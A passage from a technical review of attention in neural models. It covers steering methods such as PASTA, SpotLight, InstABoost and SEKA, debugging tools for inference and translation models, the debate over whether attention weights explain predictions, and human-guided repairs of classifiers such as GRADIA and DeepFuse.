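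Marking the formatting instruction raised the share of answers in valid JSON (a structured data format) from 60.0% to 96.6% for LLaMA-7B, an early Meta language model. In another task, the prompt gave an old fact and a new one that replaced it. Marking the new fact raised the share of cases in which the model favored it from 58.5% to 99.6%. The attention heads used for these results were chosen partly on examples of the same tasks. With heads chosen only on other tasks, the scores were 88.2% for JSON and 98.8% for the new fact.

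Emphasizing an instruction can also make a model use the rest of the prompt less well, as the JSON task shows. Each answer had to contain a person's occupation, which was stated elsewhere in the prompt. With heads chosen on other tasks, steering lowered LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON with the correct occupation from 54.9% to 49.1%. In GPT-J, an open model of similar size, steering raised valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered correct answers from 25.1% to 18.6%.

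Zhang and colleagues also found that steering every head of LLaMA-7B gave worse results on this task than no steering, and they warned against multiplying the unmarked weights by zero. Two later methods steer every head, with reported gains. The difference may be due to how strongly they steer.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) sets a target for the marked text's share of each row's attention, normally 10%. If the marked text already has that much, SpotLight leaves the row unchanged. Otherwise, it multiplies the marked weights by the target divided by their current share, then rescales the row to sum to 1. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, InstABoost, which adds the same constant B to every marked token's score before the softmax. This is equivalent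 to multiplying the marked weights by e to the power B and rescaling. The paper considers multipliers from 1 to 20. The table shows how each rule changes the marked text's share of one row, with a multiplier of 10 for InstABoost.

| Share before steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

PASTA leaves the unmarked text with very little attention, and a model may still work with this change in 50 heads but not in all of them. SpotLight changes attention much less, and often not at all. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a conjecture.

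Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters on instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. With SpotLight, the share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. With PASTA, the change ranged from −3 to +3 points. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from two paragraphs among ten, SpotLight raised exact-match scores by 2 to 6 points. For that test, the researchers marked the supporting facts because they already knew where the answer was, which a developer looking into a wrong answer may not know.

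Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 3 8B. The table gives average success rates for four groups of tasks, with 1 being perfect.

| Task group | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Answering questions | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
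| Avoiding toxic text | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Steering helped most with style. On the last two groups, no method beat giving the instruction alone, but the margins of error, between 0.07 and 0.10, are too wide to show that steering did harm.

Too much emphasis on an instruction can also make a model ignore the question. Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to sound sad and asked it to define art. With SpotLight's target at 20%, the model gave a sad definition. At 40%, it wrote about feeling sad and never mentioned art. The text was still fluent, so a check for garbled output would have missed the problem. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that an extreme target made one model's answer incoherent.

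### Steering newer models without an attention map

Many current systems use FlashAttention, a fast implementation that never stores the full attention map. This is a problem for anyone who wants to edit the weights, because there is no finished row to overwrite. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, get around it by editing the key vectors of the marked tokens before the model computes its attention. In simplified form, their method, SEKA, does this:

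$$k_j' = k_j + g P k_j, \qquad s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + \frac{g \, (q_i \cdot P k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The matrix P picks out the part of a key associated with relevance, and g sets the strength of the edit. To find P, Li and colleagues compared a text's keys when the prompt contained a question about the text with its keys when the question was unrelated. They steer only the heads in which the keys shifted the most. The change in the score depends on the query, so the same edited key can gain a lot of weight in one row and little in another, whereas a slider in a matrix changes only one row.

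In a test of 100 prompts averaging 4,362 tokens on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, PASTA increased the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and nearly doubled peak memory when processing ten prompts at once. SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt and almost no memory. An interface that displays complete attention maps has the same problem as PASTA, because a full map for a prompt of that length has about 19 million cells per head.

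Li and colleagues also compared the methods with a much simpler one, putting double asterisks around the important text. The scores below are percentages for their largest Qwen and Gemma models. In the first task, the model must again prefer a new fact to an old one. In the second, it must identify a person's occupation from a biography, and in the third, it must replace "he" and "she" with "they".

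| Model and task | No steering | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, new fact | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, occupation | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, pronouns | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma3-12B, new fact | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, occupation | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Gemma3-12B, pronouns | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 97.7 |

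PASTA, which had produced large gains on the 2023 models, still helped with new facts but made both models worse at changing pronouns. Asterisks had lowered LLaMA-7B's average score from 67.3 to 49.4 in the 2023 experiments, but here they improved every score and did about as well as SEKA on occupations. Editing attention had a large advantage only when the prompt contained two competing facts, and in that test the marked text was also the answer the researchers wanted.

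Other work from 2026 automates the marking. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026), several language models exchange messages, and a retrieval step selects which earlier sentences to emphasise. *HAS* (2026) applies steering to video summaries. It learns a separate steering strength for each of a few attention heads and keeps the scores of less important frames finite, so the model can still draw on them.

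A rough mark can help when a developer doesn't know exactly which passage the model neglected. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Without steering, the models did worst when that passage was near the middle. Marking roughly the 5th to the 25th passages with SEKA raised accuracy there considerably, while marking all 30 raised it little and sometimes lowered it. PASTA generally scored below the unsteered models with either set of marks. A developer could therefore start with a broad region and narrow it over several runs, but the region has to leave some of the prompt unmarked.

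## Deciding whether attention caused the error

If editing an attention weight changes the output, the output depends on that weight. But the weight may not have caused the error, because almost any edit can change a prediction when two outputs have nearly equal scores. To find the cause, a developer also has to choose a suitable example, check the other stages of the model, and compare the edit with others that should make no difference.

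### Choosing a case

NLIZE gives each sentence pair a stability score. The tool replaces one noun or verb at a time with a synonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and reruns the model on each new pair. The score is the share of new pairs that keep the original predicted label. Liu and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than ten new pairs are unreliable. With five pairs, one badly chosen synonym can lower the score by 0.2.

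Bad synonyms are common because WordNet defines the term broadly and nothing checks that the new sentence makes sense. Even a good synonym may be slightly broader or narrower than the word it replaces, which can turn an entailment into a non-entailment. Liu and colleagues think this partly explains why stability differed sharply between entailment predictions and predictions of the other two labels. Many of the least stable predictions were also close to the boundary between two labels.

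The score measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that gives the same wrong label to all 100 pairs scores 1. Stable errors are probably better cases for testing attention. If a prediction is close to the decision boundary, many small edits will correct it, so a successful edit is weak evidence. If one particular edit corrects a stable error, the result is harder to attribute to luck.

The translation tool by Munz and colleagues ranks the sentences of a document on several measures, two of which use attention. One, confidence, is based on how attention is distributed over the input and output tokens, and a higher score is usually better. The other, the coverage penalty, rises when some source words get too little attention. Munz and colleagues expect sentences with both low confidence and a high coverage penalty to be the most likely mistranslations.

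These measures help developers find errors but can make explanations of them circular. If a developer picks a sentence because one of its words got little attention, the attention map will always show that, so it is no evidence that attention caused the error. Stability scores avoid this problem because they depend only on the model's predictions.

### Skipped and repeated words

Munz and colleagues' graph view makes two common translation errors easy to see. A source word with hardly any lines may be missing from the translation, and a source word with thick lines to several output words may appear more than once. One example is the skipped "zweisprachigen" ("bilingual"), which a reader could easily have missed because the English sentence was still correct and fluent without it.

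The lines are less informative about the cause. An older recurrent model, which reads a sentence word by word, translated only the beginning of another sentence and gave the remaining source words almost no attention. The model computes attention weights only when it produces an output word, so once it ended the translation, the remaining words could receive no more attention. The low weights could be a result of stopping early as easily as the reason for it. A developer could test this by raising the weight of the first untranslated word at the point where the model stopped. If the model then continued translating, the low weight would be a more credible cause.

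The tool translated the one-word heading "Beispiele" ("Examples") by writing "Examples" twice. The attention view linked both copies to "Beispiele", the only word in the heading. The suggested alternatives also repeated the word, and the correct translation appeared only when the user increased to four the number of partial translations the search kept. This suggests that the search was at least partly responsible, even though the error was visible in the attention view.

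### Testing each stage in turn

In the example of the missing "dark", Strobelt and colleagues used a search error to show how to rule out the other stages. The German sentence was "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model's translation ended "when it gets to the streets". Their analyst treated each of the five stages as a suspect:

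| Stage | What the analyst checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The 20 vectors from the training data closest to the one for "dunkel" | Mostly similar uses of the word |
| Decoder | The closest training examples for the states at "gets" and "streets" | Both states could lead to "dark", "darker" or "darkness" |
| Attention | The link for the word after "gets" | Very strong link to "dunkel" |
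| Prediction | The most likely next words | "To" only just ahead of "dark" |
| Search | The tree of partial translations | No branch containing "dark" |

The analyst concluded that the search had kept too few partial translations. A search can drop the right translation even when the right word is a close second. Suppose the search keeps two partial translations at each step. One ends in "gets" and has a probability of 0.20, and the other ends in "comes" and has a probability of 0.13. After "gets", the next word has a probability of 0.31 of being "to" and 0.30 of being "dark". After "comes", "to" has a probability of 0.50. The products are 0.065 for "comes to", 0.062 for "gets to" and 0.060 for "gets dark", so the search drops "gets dark". If the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.8 after "dark" but only 0.5 after "to", the translation with "gets dark" would have had the highest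 final probability, at 0.048, compared with 0.033 for "comes to" and 0.031 for "gets to". The search would have kept it if it had kept three partial translations at each step.

The evidence that the search caused the error is good but incomplete. Forcing the model to output "dark" corrected the translation, but it bypassed both the prediction stage and the search. Rerunning the model with a wider search and no forced word would have helped distinguish between these two possible causes. Strobelt and colleagues say a wider search would probably have worked, but they don't report trying it.

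The analyst also ruled out the attention stage only by looking at its weights. A strong link to the right word makes an attention error unlikely, though it doesn't show how much the prediction relied on that link. Editing the weights could have shown whether even more attention to "dunkel" would rank "dark" above "to".

### Correct attention with a wrong answer, and the reverse

Liu and colleagues tested whether poor alignment caused the snowball error, in which replacing "pile" with "heap" changed the model's prediction from entailment to neutral. They edited the attention weights so that the two words aligned, but this moved the prediction only to the boundary between the two labels. They concluded that the model did not treat a heap of snow and a pile of snow as the same thing, and that the error might come from the encoder or the word vectors.

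This conclusion fits how Parikh and colleagues' model works. Perfect alignment makes the model compare "pile" only with "heap", but it can't make their vectors alike. If the two vectors are far apart, the comparison still looks like a mismatch.

Another possible explanation is that the edit changed only the map from the premise to the hypothesis. In that case, "heap" still attended to the wrong premise words in the opposite map, and half of the alignment error remained. A developer would need to edit both maps before concluding that the encoder caused the error.

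A model can also predict correctly even when its attention looks wrong. Given "A couple is taking a break from bicycling" and "Sisters sit next to their bikes", one model correctly predicted neutral but aligned the unrelated words "taking" and "next". One of the language-processing students who tried NLIZE found another correct prediction with a wrong alignment, as well as a wrong prediction that stayed wrong after he corrected the alignment.

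These examples show why an odd alignment is weak evidence on its own. If odd alignments are about as common in correct predictions as in wrong ones, finding one in a wrong prediction does little to explain the error. A developer should therefore look at similar sentences that the model gets right before deciding that the attention map is unusual.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that faithful weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that very different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both properties on BiLSTMs, recurrent models that read a text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole text.

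The first test compared attention with two other measures. One used gradients, which estimate how much the prediction would change if the input changed slightly. The other, called leave-one-out, removed each word in turn and recorded the change in the prediction. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs (ignoring ties). The test was also run on a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention. The ranges below cover the average for each label.

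| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, simple model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

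Attention agreed only modestly with gradients and leave-one-out in the BiLSTMs, and much better in the simple model. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because attention in a BiLSTM is based on vectors that already mix information from many words, while the display shows each weight next to a single word. They acknowledge that many unimportant words in a text could lower τ. Still, gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention. Leave-one-out did not follow this pattern on natural language inference, the task NLIZE was built for.

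In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found many cases where the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same, within 0.01 for classification. In a negative film review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste". The search moved the attention to other words, including "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative.

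They measured the distance between two rows of weights, α and β, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \alpha_i \log \frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \beta_i \log \frac{\beta_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \beta_i}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two rows of attention weights is 0 when the rows are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when they put all their weight on different words. Changing (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.37. Jain and Wallace often found weights that were near the maximum divergence from the original weights but left the prediction almost unchanged. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words in those notes were strong evidence, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

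Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but challenged the second test. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. This gave the search a lot of freedom, since for a film review of average length it could adjust 179 weights, one per token, to reproduce a single number. Finding such weights also doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

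They ran several tests of their own, also on recurrent models. In one, they trained models that always spread their attention evenly. In another, they used fixed attention weights to guide a simple model that looked at each word without its context. The weights came from either an ordinary BiLSTM or an "adversary", a BiLSTM trained to copy the ordinary model's predictions while using different attention weights. The table shows F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

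| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, even weights | Simple model, even weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

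Equal attention weights barely lowered the score on single sentences, and lowered it only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball newsgroup posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace also found their lowest correlations on the newsgroup posts, so those results may reflect the task more than attention in general.

The simple model performed well with the learned weights, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four tasks, and on both sentiment tasks it did worse with them than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points. On notes for patients without diabetes, these models' attention weights already differed a lot, which makes the large differences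 found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

Even so, the results with adversaries partly support Jain and Wallace. On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train an adversary that predicted about as well as the original model, though its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 to 0.51 on the divergence scale. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation is for. Attention may give a plausible account of a prediction, but researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful account.

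Later work has narrowed the disagreement without settling it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a large divergence can't distinguish a misleading explanation from a valid alternative unless the plausible explanations are already known. In a review containing both "waste" and "boring", for example, attention to either word would make sense. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), pushing attention away from the original reduced performance sharply when the trained model's parameters were carried over, but not when an entirely new model was trained. Attention also agreed better with the importance of the model's internal vectors than with that of the input words, which supports the idea that mixing information across words causes much of the mismatch. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the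 adversarial training method failed to produce different attention for question answering and natural language inference. This may mean that attention matters more in those tasks, or only that the training method didn't suit them.

Editing attention in NLIZE overwrites the weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, as Jain and Wallace did in their experiments. Their results suggest that many such edits will have little effect, because other words' vectors contain the same information. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, because an edited row of weights may be one the model would never compute. Jain and Wallace didn't test translation models or models with attention in both directions, such as BiDAF and Parikh and colleagues' model. The basic version of Parikh and colleagues' model doesn't combine information across words before attention, so it probably behaves more like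 Jain and Wallace's simple model than like a BiLSTM.

### Evidence from transformers

The 2019 figures come from recurrent models with a single attention step, so they don't apply directly to transformers. The underlying concern still applies, because vectors in a transformer's deeper layers also mix information from many words. The steering experiments described earlier show that large changes to attention can alter a transformer's output, but not that the original weights caused the errors that steering corrected.

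*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared a language model's attention when it followed instructions not to use a particular word with its attention when it failed to follow them. In the group of prompts with the most failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, while "Do not" received 0.006 in both. A developer who saw only a failure might have concluded that the model failed because it attended more to the word than to "Do not", but it did the same when it succeeded. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them. The paper also warns that attention weights show where information is routed but do not directly measure whether the model uses it.

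Other recent work tries to explain why a weight is high. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the parts of query and key vectors that make two tokens match on a particular property. They first tested the method on a single small attention head that had to pick the right item out of 16, each with two hidden properties. When they swapped the parts of the keys that represented both properties between the right item and another, all of the attention moved to the other item. Swapping randomly chosen parts of the same size moved much less of it.

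The random swaps show that the result depended on which part of the vectors changed, not just how much of them changed. However, the test measured attention and did not establish whether a wrong weight had caused a wrong answer. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues also applied the method to two larger language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, to split attention scores into contributions from known properties and an unexplained remainder.

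A transformer's error may also come from outside the network. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) presents a debugging tool for models that find names of people, organisations and places in Arabic and English text. An early Arabic version of BERT scored 84.2 on this task, while the English BERT scored above 92.4, although the Arabic model had more training text. Younes examines the data and the model together because poor word splitting and inconsistent labels could each contribute to the gap. If the human label is wrong, editing attention until the model's output matches it makes the model worse.

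### Checks before blaming a weight

Before blaming a weight, a developer should compare the edit to that weight with similar edits chosen at random. In the snowball example, suppose the edit raised the "pile"-to-"heap" weight from 0.1 to 0.9. Each random edit could instead raise the weight from "pile" to another word, such as "coat" or "hat", to 0.9. If these edits also moved the prediction to the boundary, correcting the alignment would have had no special effect, and the model might be reacting to any large disturbance.

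A random edit of matching size is harder to find when the suspect edit removes a large weight. A row that sums to 1 can't contain two weights of 0.8, so the random edits have to come from other rows or, in a transformer, other heads. One random edit isn't enough, because it may happen to hit an important link. If the suspect weight were no different from the rest, editing it would have a larger effect than each of 19 random edits only 1 time in 20.

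The developer should also check whether the output changed because other weights rose when the tool rescaled the row. Moving the removed weight to several words in turn would help show this. If the output improves wherever the weight goes, the improvement probably comes from removing the original link.

Removing the token altogether is a broader test. It reruns the whole model, so it also removes information that the token passed to its neighbours. But it can change the right answer. In the example of the green jacket and the green tea, removing "green" from the hypothesis makes entailment correct, so the developer would have to remove it from the premise instead. The results of these tests are easiest to interpret together:

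| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The suspect edit corrects the output, but random edits don't | The error depended on this weight |
| Random edits correct the output about as often | The prediction is fragile, and the suspect weight isn't special |
| The edit does nothing, but removing the token corrects the output | The token matters, but its information reaches the output by another route |
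| The edit corrects the output, but removing the token doesn't | The edit may have worked through a side effect, such as the weights that rose |
| Neither changes the output | The token is probably not the cause, unless other words carry the same information |

Even the first result doesn't prove that the attention stage caused the error, because an attention edit can compensate for a mistake elsewhere. The developer therefore also needs to change other components while keeping the original attention. In the snowball example, the developer would replace the vector for "heap" with the one for "pile" and hold the attention weights fixed, since the model would otherwise compute new weights from the new vector. If the prediction became entailment, a better vector would be enough to correct the error. If it became entailment only when the developer also corrected the alignment, both stages would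 have contributed.

In a transformer, a developer can run the model on a similar sentence that it gets right, then copy the output of one head or feed-forward network into the failed run. If a feed-forward network's output corrects the error and the suspect head's output doesn't, the head is an unlikely cause. If each output corrects the error on its own, the developer hasn't identified a single cause but has two possible places to make a repair.

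## Turning a diagnosis into a lasting repair

An attention edit repairs only one run because a model computes new attention weights for every input from its stored parameters, such as the matrices that produce query and key vectors. Liu and colleagues removed the link between the two greens without changing those parameters, so the model would restore the link and predict entailment again if someone reentered the same two sentences. Attention steering repeats an edit on every run, but someone still has to choose what to mark.

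A lasting repair changes the model's parameters, so it also affects other inputs. Parikh and colleagues' basic model currently answers entailment for the original premise, "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea", and the hypothesis "A woman is drinking green tea". That answer is wrong, but it would be right if the premise were "A woman in a jacket is drinking green tea". The two premises contain the same words and the model ignores word order, so it has to give both pairs the same answer. Any change to the parameters that corrects the first pair will therefore break the second. A proper repair would need a different design that gives the model information about word order or grammar.

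### Forcing a new label in NLIZE

In NLIZE, the user can demand a different label by dragging the point that represents the prediction. An optimiser then looks for new parameters W′ that minimise this quantity:

$$C \, J(W') + \lVert W' - W_o \rVert^2$$

J is the loss on the corrected label, which is high when the model gives that label a low probability. The second term sums the squared changes from the original parameters, W_o. The weight C sets the trade-off between fitting the new label and keeping the parameters close to their original values. If C is close to 0, the model hardly changes and the prediction stays wrong. A very large C makes the model fit the new label closely, even if the parameters have to move far. Liu and colleagues adapted this objective from an older training method called MIRA because ordinary training on one example could alter the model in unexpected ways.

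For small changes, the best change is −Cg/2, where g is the gradient of the loss, and it reduces the loss by about C‖g‖²/2. Doubling C therefore doubles the size of every change. If one stage's gradient is a third as long as another's, its parameters move a third as far and reduce the loss by a ninth as much.

The user can let the optimiser change one or more of the encoder, the attention stage and the classifier, which gives seven options. Liu and colleagues tried all seven on a sentence pair that the model had labelled entailment instead of neutral. Six moved the prediction close to 100% neutral, but changing only the attention stage did not produce the right label. The language-processing experts suggested that attention mainly combines the meanings of words, while the encoder and classifier can change how the model represents those meanings.

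That explanation is plausible, but one pair can't establish it. An attention edit was enough to correct the two greens, so the attention stage matters more in some pairs than in others. The attention stage may also have had a smaller gradient on this pair, in which case a larger C might have let it produce the right label.

The six successful updates are also weak evidence, because Liu and colleagues don't report how the updates affected other pairs. A classifier can satisfy the objective with a small parameter change that favours neutral everywhere, and this can change many other predictions. Suppose entailment has a probability of 0.6 and neutral 0.3. Most classifiers have an adjustable constant for each label, and raising the one for neutral by 0.7 would put neutral ahead. This change has a penalty of only 0.49, but it would also flip every other pair in which entailment leads neutral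 by a factor of two or less.

The NLIZE display that groups nearly 10,000 development pairs into blocks by their true and predicted labels could reveal this damage. A developer who redrew it after the update would see the block of entailment pairs wrongly labelled neutral grow. NLIZE also shows how far the parameters in each stage moved, but that wouldn't show the damage.

### Retraining on corrected translations

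In the translation tool by Munz and colleagues, users correct the output, and ordinary training updates the model's parameters. After the user corrects a few sentences of a document, the tool trains the model further on them and retranslates the rest. It highlights what changed, and the user can accept the new translations or correct more sentences and repeat the process.

Munz and colleagues demonstrated this on the German Wikipedia article about machine translation, using models trained on general text. The article contains the abbreviation "MÜ" 29 times, and the models initially never translated it as "MT", the correct English abbreviation. After Munz and colleagues corrected fewer than five occurrences and retrained the models, both an older recurrent model and a transformer translated all or almost all of the occurrences correctly. At least 25 of these were in text that nobody had corrected,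 so the models had learned more than the few corrected sentences.

To limit the changes, Munz and colleagues froze part of each model. In the transformer, they trained only the decoder, which includes the heads that attend to the source sentence. Retraining may therefore have changed the attention weights too, although the user had only supplied the right words. For this kind of error, a developer may not need to know which attention weight was at fault.

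The demonstration covers one term in one article. Munz and colleagues don't report whether the article's other sentences got better or worse, or whether the models still translated general text as well as before. Training on a handful of sentences could teach a model to write "MT" for other abbreviations too. It's also unclear how the models would translate "MÜ" where it stands for something else. A simpler fix, replacing "MÜ" with "MT" in the German before translating, might have worked just as well without changing the model.

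Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, review 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair text models. They warn that improvements to individual predictions can together make a model worse overall, and that each update should preserve the benefits of earlier ones. In one of the more encouraging studies, crowd workers marked words that a text classifier should not have relied on. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model, which generalised better after each of three rounds.

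### Training a model where to look

A developer can also mark the parts of an input that the model should have relied on and train it to use them. The three systems below do this for image classifiers. They call their displays attention maps, but these are saliency maps calculated after the prediction with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each region of the image contributed to the score for a class. The classifiers don't use these maps to make predictions, whereas a transformer's attention weights are part of the computation that produces its answer. The results therefore show whether human guidance about location can improve a model, but not whether it would work on attention weights.

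In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) worked with a model that classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. Such models often rely on objects that happen to appear more often with one group, such as snowboards or kitchenware. An annotator checked whether each saliency map covered enough of the person to classify them and whether it included anything irrelevant. If the map or the prediction was wrong, the annotator drew a mask over the area the model should have used.

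Their training method, GRADIA, combines two losses for each of these images:

$$\lambda \, L_{\text{label}} + (1 - \lambda) \, L_{\text{map}}$$

The first is the usual loss on the label, and the second measures the difference between the model's map and the annotator's mask. The balance between them, λ, can differ between groups of images. For example, if a prediction was right but its map was unreasonable, a λ below 0.5 gives more weight to the second loss. The original training images have no masks, so they contribute only the label loss.

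Gao and colleagues split 5,000 photographs into 3,500 for training, 750 for finding faults and 750 for testing. The annotator drew 295 masks. The table compares GRADIA with fine-tuning on labels alone. Three people judged whether each test map was reasonable, and the majority view was used.

| Result on the 750 test images | Labels only | Labels and masks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, reasonable map | 306 | 518 |
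| Right answer, unreasonable map | 310 | 104 |
| Wrong answer, reasonable map | 33 | 94 |
| Wrong answer, unreasonable map | 101 | 34 |

The share of reasonable maps rose from 45.2% to 81.6%, but accuracy rose only from 82.13% to 82.93%, a gain of six correct images that was not statistically significant. The share of errors with reasonable maps rose from a quarter with labels alone to nearly three-quarters with masks, so the model often focused on the person and still misclassified the image. Gao and colleagues noticed that the highlighted areas had also shrunk, sometimes until they contained nothing recognisable, which may account for some of these errors.

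Masks helped more when there were few training images. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from each class. Adding masks improved it by 7.7% with one training image per class, 5.8% with five, 3.3% with ten and 1.9% with 50. Drawing a mask takes longer than choosing a label, so a fairer comparison would give the model without masks as many extra labelled images as a person could produce in the time spent drawing the masks.

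An older method did worse with 433 masks. The share of its maps that people considered reasonable fell from 22.9% to 5.9%, because the maps had spread to include more of the background. A developer who checked only the overlap between the maps and the areas marked by people would have thought the repair had worked, because the average overlap rose from 0.19 to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match.

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepFuse, an interface built around a similar training method and tested with 12 developers. To introduce an error, the researchers put a green star on a third of the training photographs of men. In the images used for finding faults and for testing, they put the star on every photograph of a woman and on none of the photographs of men. The model correctly classified 74% of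 images without stars but only 47.6% of the test images.

DeepFuse groups the saliency maps by the objects they highlight, and an object-detection network suggests a better outline for each faulty map. Users accept the outline or redraw it. This part took them 12 to 47 minutes. Retraining took at least a few hours, so they returned the next day to see the results.

| Model | Test accuracy | Reasonable maps |
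|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuning with outlines, average of 12 models | 82.95% | 89.55% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, and the outlines added about 4 points. All 12 developers' models beat the one with ordinary fine-tuning, but there was only one such model, so it isn't clear how much its accuracy would vary between training runs. Sun and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but they list 12 results on each side of their test and appear to have counted the single ordinary model 12 times.

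The placement of the stars is a bigger problem. Both the repair images and the test images had stars only on women, so a model could score well by reversing its mistake and treating the star as a sign of a woman. The better maps suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but the test needed photographs of men with stars to rule it out. Half of the developers also worried that choosing the right area can be subjective.

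Drawing outlines is slow, so *Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with clicks. Users left-click where the classifier should focus and right-click regions it should ignore. Training moves the centre of the saliency map towards the left clicks and reduces saliency in the rejected regions. The centre is a rough target, because a map split evenly between the sky on either side of an aeroplane also has its centre on the aeroplane.

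Sixteen students used the system on pictures of aeroplanes and boats. They tried both clicks and outlines, with images chosen either at random or because their saliency maps were typical of the dataset. Each combination took 45 minutes. The model started at 81.14% accuracy.

| Marking method | Choice of images | Seconds per image | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Random | 8.66 | 82.04% |
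| Clicks | Random | 6.68 | 82.17% |
| Outlines | Typical maps | 7.32 | 83.08% |
| Clicks | Typical maps | 5.31 | 84.29% |

Clicking was faster than outlining, and choosing typical maps saved more time because many of the images shared the same error. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about attention, because every model also trained on the images' labels and He and colleagues' user study had no condition with labels alone. Labels could account for some or all of the gains of 0.9 to 3.2 points. Faster marking also let people mark more images in 45 minutes, so the higher accuracy with clicks doesn't mean that a click is a better guide than an outline.

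### Applying the idea to text models

One study that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni review supervised attention weights. The model answered questions about tables, people marked the parts of the table and question that mattered, and the researchers trained the weights to match. The review also reports that people without technical training are poor at adjusting numerical weights. Asking them to mark the relevant words is probably more reliable than giving them sliders.

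In a transformer, the developer would first have to decide which heads to train. Training all 144 heads in the base version of BERT to attend to the same marked words could stop some of them from performing other useful functions, such as tracking word positions.

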